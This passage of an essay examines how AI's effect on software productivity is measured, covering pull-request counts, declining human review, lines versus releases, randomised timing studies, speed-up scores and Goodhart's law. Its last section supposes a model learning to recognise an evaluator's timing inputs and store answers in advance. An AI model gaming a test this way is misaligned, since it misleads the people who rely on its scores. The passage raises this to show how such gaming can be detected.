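The ninth question, on construct validity, matters here because the share of pull requests written with AI can be only loosely related to the increase in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on another software company, where about 90% of pull requests eventually carried a label marking them as AI-authored. If developers had kept writing as many pull requests without AI as before, a 90% share would have meant a tenfold increase in output. The number per active developer rose only by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. About 4 of the 44 had no AI label, so AI had taken over most of the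 work that developers used to do without it. If AI only took over existing work, a company could reach 90% with no increase in output.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Who directs a project is more informative than who types the code, but Anthropic's own models rate the projects. If they overstate Claude's role, the index will be too high, and a new rating model could change the index even if the research stayed the same. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people who know the projects independently rate a sample.

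| Figure | What it measures | What readers may take it to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Where the code came from | AI's share of the engineering, or the gain in productivity |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Model ratings of who directed the work | How far AI research runs without people |
| Pull requests per developer | How many packages of changes a developer submits | Productivity |
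| Speed-up of a program | The old running time divided by the new one | The agent's engineering ability |

### Twice as many pull requests

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

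Output doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with accumulated use. That later growth is harder to attribute to AI, because productive developers also accumulate more AI use.

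Two other methods compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI. They give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but acknowledge that its size is less certain than its direction.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. At the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests with new features had grown 2.1 times and those with bug fixes 2.6 times, so the increase wasn't mainly routine maintenance. But larger changes can also mean wordier code, and more bug fixes can mean more bugs. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

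The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. However, the checks before merging had changed. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the output per developer gives rough monthly figures:

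| Pull requests per active developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1 times |
| With a human review | 19 | 30 | 1.6 times |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 8 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| Without any human review | 2 | 14 | 6 times |

Automated review filled much of the gap, as its coverage rose from 19% to 84%. If it finds faults as well as people do, the count of pull requests still means roughly what it did before. If not, part of the increase in output came from lower standards, and the faults may appear only later. The count also leaves out cost. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

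Human review has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI research projects on GitHub, where about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI continued to receive a human review. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But weighting the data by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

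### From lines of code to releases

Ralph and colleagues describe a causal web that runs from a new tool to the success of a software project. Outcomes close to the tool, such as lines of code, are easy to study but matter little in practice, while distant ones, such as the project's success, matter more but have many other causes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several outcomes along the way for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

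The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version of a program packaged for users. The last column adds the effect of agents that work on their own.

| Outcome | Increase with autocomplete | Further increase with interactive agents | Total with all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 17.3 times |
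| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 1.3 times |

AI appears to multiply output by 17 when output is measured in lines of code, but to raise it by only 30% when measured in releases. Comparing releases with commits, which rose by 180%, is slightly unfair because autonomous agents can't publish releases. Excluding those agents' commits, the rise was about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

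Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to review, combine and publish the code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and above one, more of either could largely make up for a lack of the other. The estimate comes from a simple model fitted to the autocomplete results alone, so it is only suggestive.

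Another explanation is that AI writes wordier code, which would inflate line counts without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may affect lines and files, but doubt that it explains the pattern for commits and pull requests. They also found that commits had not become smaller.

Release counts are also an imperfect measure of useful output. A team that publishes a new version every month could double the features in each one without raising the count, so the 30% may understate the gain. The estimate also covers only developers who had published releases before adopting AI.

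These figures are all averages of individual percentage changes, so they can differ greatly from the change in total output. In an example from the study, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study's data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

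Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the resulting software. The number of new applications rose in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores and changed little on SourceForge, a download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. These counts also exclude software that companies write for internal use, which may account for much of the benefit.

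### How long the same work takes

Researchers can avoid counting output if they fix the work in advance and measure how long it takes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they knew well. They randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear faster by writing more lines or splitting the work into more pull requests.

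Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The result applies to experienced developers working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues do not claim that it holds elsewhere. More broadly, surveys that ask developers whether they were faster provide weak evidence, even right after the work. The study's time measurements also relied on developers' reports of how long they spent on each task, but reporting this is easier than estimating how long a task would have taken under other conditions.

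In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and it published the first results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Tasks took 10 of the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Working time was also hard to record when a developer started an agent on one task and worked on another while waiting. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates.

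Even an accurately measured time saving can overstate the gain in productivity. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The work is done ten times faster, but if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart, it may be worth no more than an hour of ordinary work. METR (2026) estimated from records of seven of its technical staff that Claude Code made assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, and warned that the overall gain in productivity was probably much smaller. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but the answers are again self-reported.

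### Speed-up as a score

Some open-ended tasks ask an agent to make a program run as fast as possible. The score is the speed-up, which is the old running time divided by the new one. Unlike a pass rate, a speed-up has no fixed maximum, so it can still distinguish agents that would all pass an ordinary test. Anthropic reports that when its models were given the task of optimising code that trains AI models, their speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times within a year.

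Running time is a ratio scale. If the original program took an hour, a threefold speed-up reduces this to 20 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up to 69 seconds. The second program is about 17 times as fast as the first. It doesn't follow that the newer model is 17 times as good an engineer, because other equally accurate descriptions of the same two programs give different ratios:

| Way of describing the result | Earlier model | Later model | Ratio |
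|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 3 | 52 | 17.3 |
| Share of running time removed | 67% | 98% | 1.5 |
| Number of times the speed doubled | 1.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

The later model scores higher on all three measures, but none of them is the natural scale of engineering ability. Kaner and Bond make the same point about counting the bugs that software testers find. The count is a ratio scale for a tester's quality only if finding twice as many bugs makes someone twice as good a tester. It is an interval scale only if going from 950 bugs to 1,000 is the same improvement as going from 1 to 51. If neither is true, the count can at most rank the testers.

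A speed-up also depends on how slow the original program was. Suppose that 98% of a program's running time goes into one badly written loop. An agent that makes the loop's running time negligible gets a speed-up of about 50 from a single idea. Making everything else run twice as fast would give a speed-up of only 1.01, even if it took far more skill. On a program that experts have already tuned, a speed-up of 1.2 might be excellent. It is therefore safest to compare two models on the same program and the same computer, and even then a result on one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

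The choice of average can change how agents rank across several tasks. If agent A achieves a speed-up of 4 on each of two programs, and agent B achieves 1 and 9, B has the higher arithmetic mean (5 against 4), but A has the higher geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two speed-ups (4 against 3). The geometric mean has the advantage that a slower original version of one program would multiply every agent's mean by the same factor, leaving the ranking unchanged.

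Evaluators could build a scale of ability by setting several thresholds for each program, such as speed-ups of 2, 5 and 20 times, and treating them as ordered scores. With enough programs and agents, they could then fit the version of the Rasch model that Bergersen and colleagues used for Java developers, and check whether it holds. They could also measure how long human experts need to reach each threshold, which would relate the scores to human working time.

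### Designs scored by simulation

The same problem arises outside software. EngDesign, a benchmark of engineering design tasks, uses simulation to score AI models' designs. Suppose the task is to design the lightest metal bracket that can carry a given load. Mass is a ratio scale, so a 1-kilogram bracket is half as heavy as a 2-kilogram one. But the agent that designed it isn't necessarily twice as good an engineer, since the first kilogram may be easy to remove and the next hundred grams very hard. If the simulation only checks whether a design meets its requirements, the benchmark produces a pass rate, which has the same limits as a pass rate on coding tasks.

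Simulation adds another source of error. A simulated bracket is only a model of a real one, unlike a program, which can be timed directly, at least on the test computer. The simulation may leave out vibration, corrosion or the difficulty of making the part. An agent that tries thousands of designs may settle on one that does well because of such an omission. To find out how often this happens, evaluators would have to build and test some of the winning designs.

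### When a metric becomes a target

The last of Kaner and Bond's ten questions concerns what people do to improve a measured result. They use two terms from the management researcher Robert Austin. Measurement causes distortion if it gives employees a reason to improve the numbers in ways that harm the organisation's real goals. It is dysfunctional if employees provide less value than they would have without measurement. A tester who gets a bonus for each bug reported might report twenty trivial ones and skip the difficult search for one that destroys data. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

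The company that doubled its pull requests is a useful test of this principle because everyone knew the target. If developers had mainly been responding to pressure, output should have jumped soon after the announcement, even among those who didn't use AI. He et al. found only a small change at that date, and most of the gain came as developers used AI more. This is fair evidence that developers weren't simply inflating the count. But nobody measured the value of the extra code, so the target could still have been dysfunctional in Austin's sense. Human review, which wasn't part of the target, became less common and less thorough.

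A score can also become a target if a developer trains an AI model to raise it. On an optimisation task, the model might learn to write faster programs, or it might learn to recognise the evaluator's timing inputs and store the answers in advance. Both raise the measured speed-up, but only the first helps a user with new inputs. Evaluators can distinguish them by timing the program on inputs the model has never seen and checking that the results are correct.

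He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Such targets would have drawn attention to the decline in human review, but reviewers can meet a target for written comments by writing empty ones. A company could instead pick a few merged pull requests at random each month and ask an engineer who didn't work on them to examine them thoroughly. This takes more work than counting, but developers can't know in advance which changes will be picked, so the surest way to do well is to write good code in every change.
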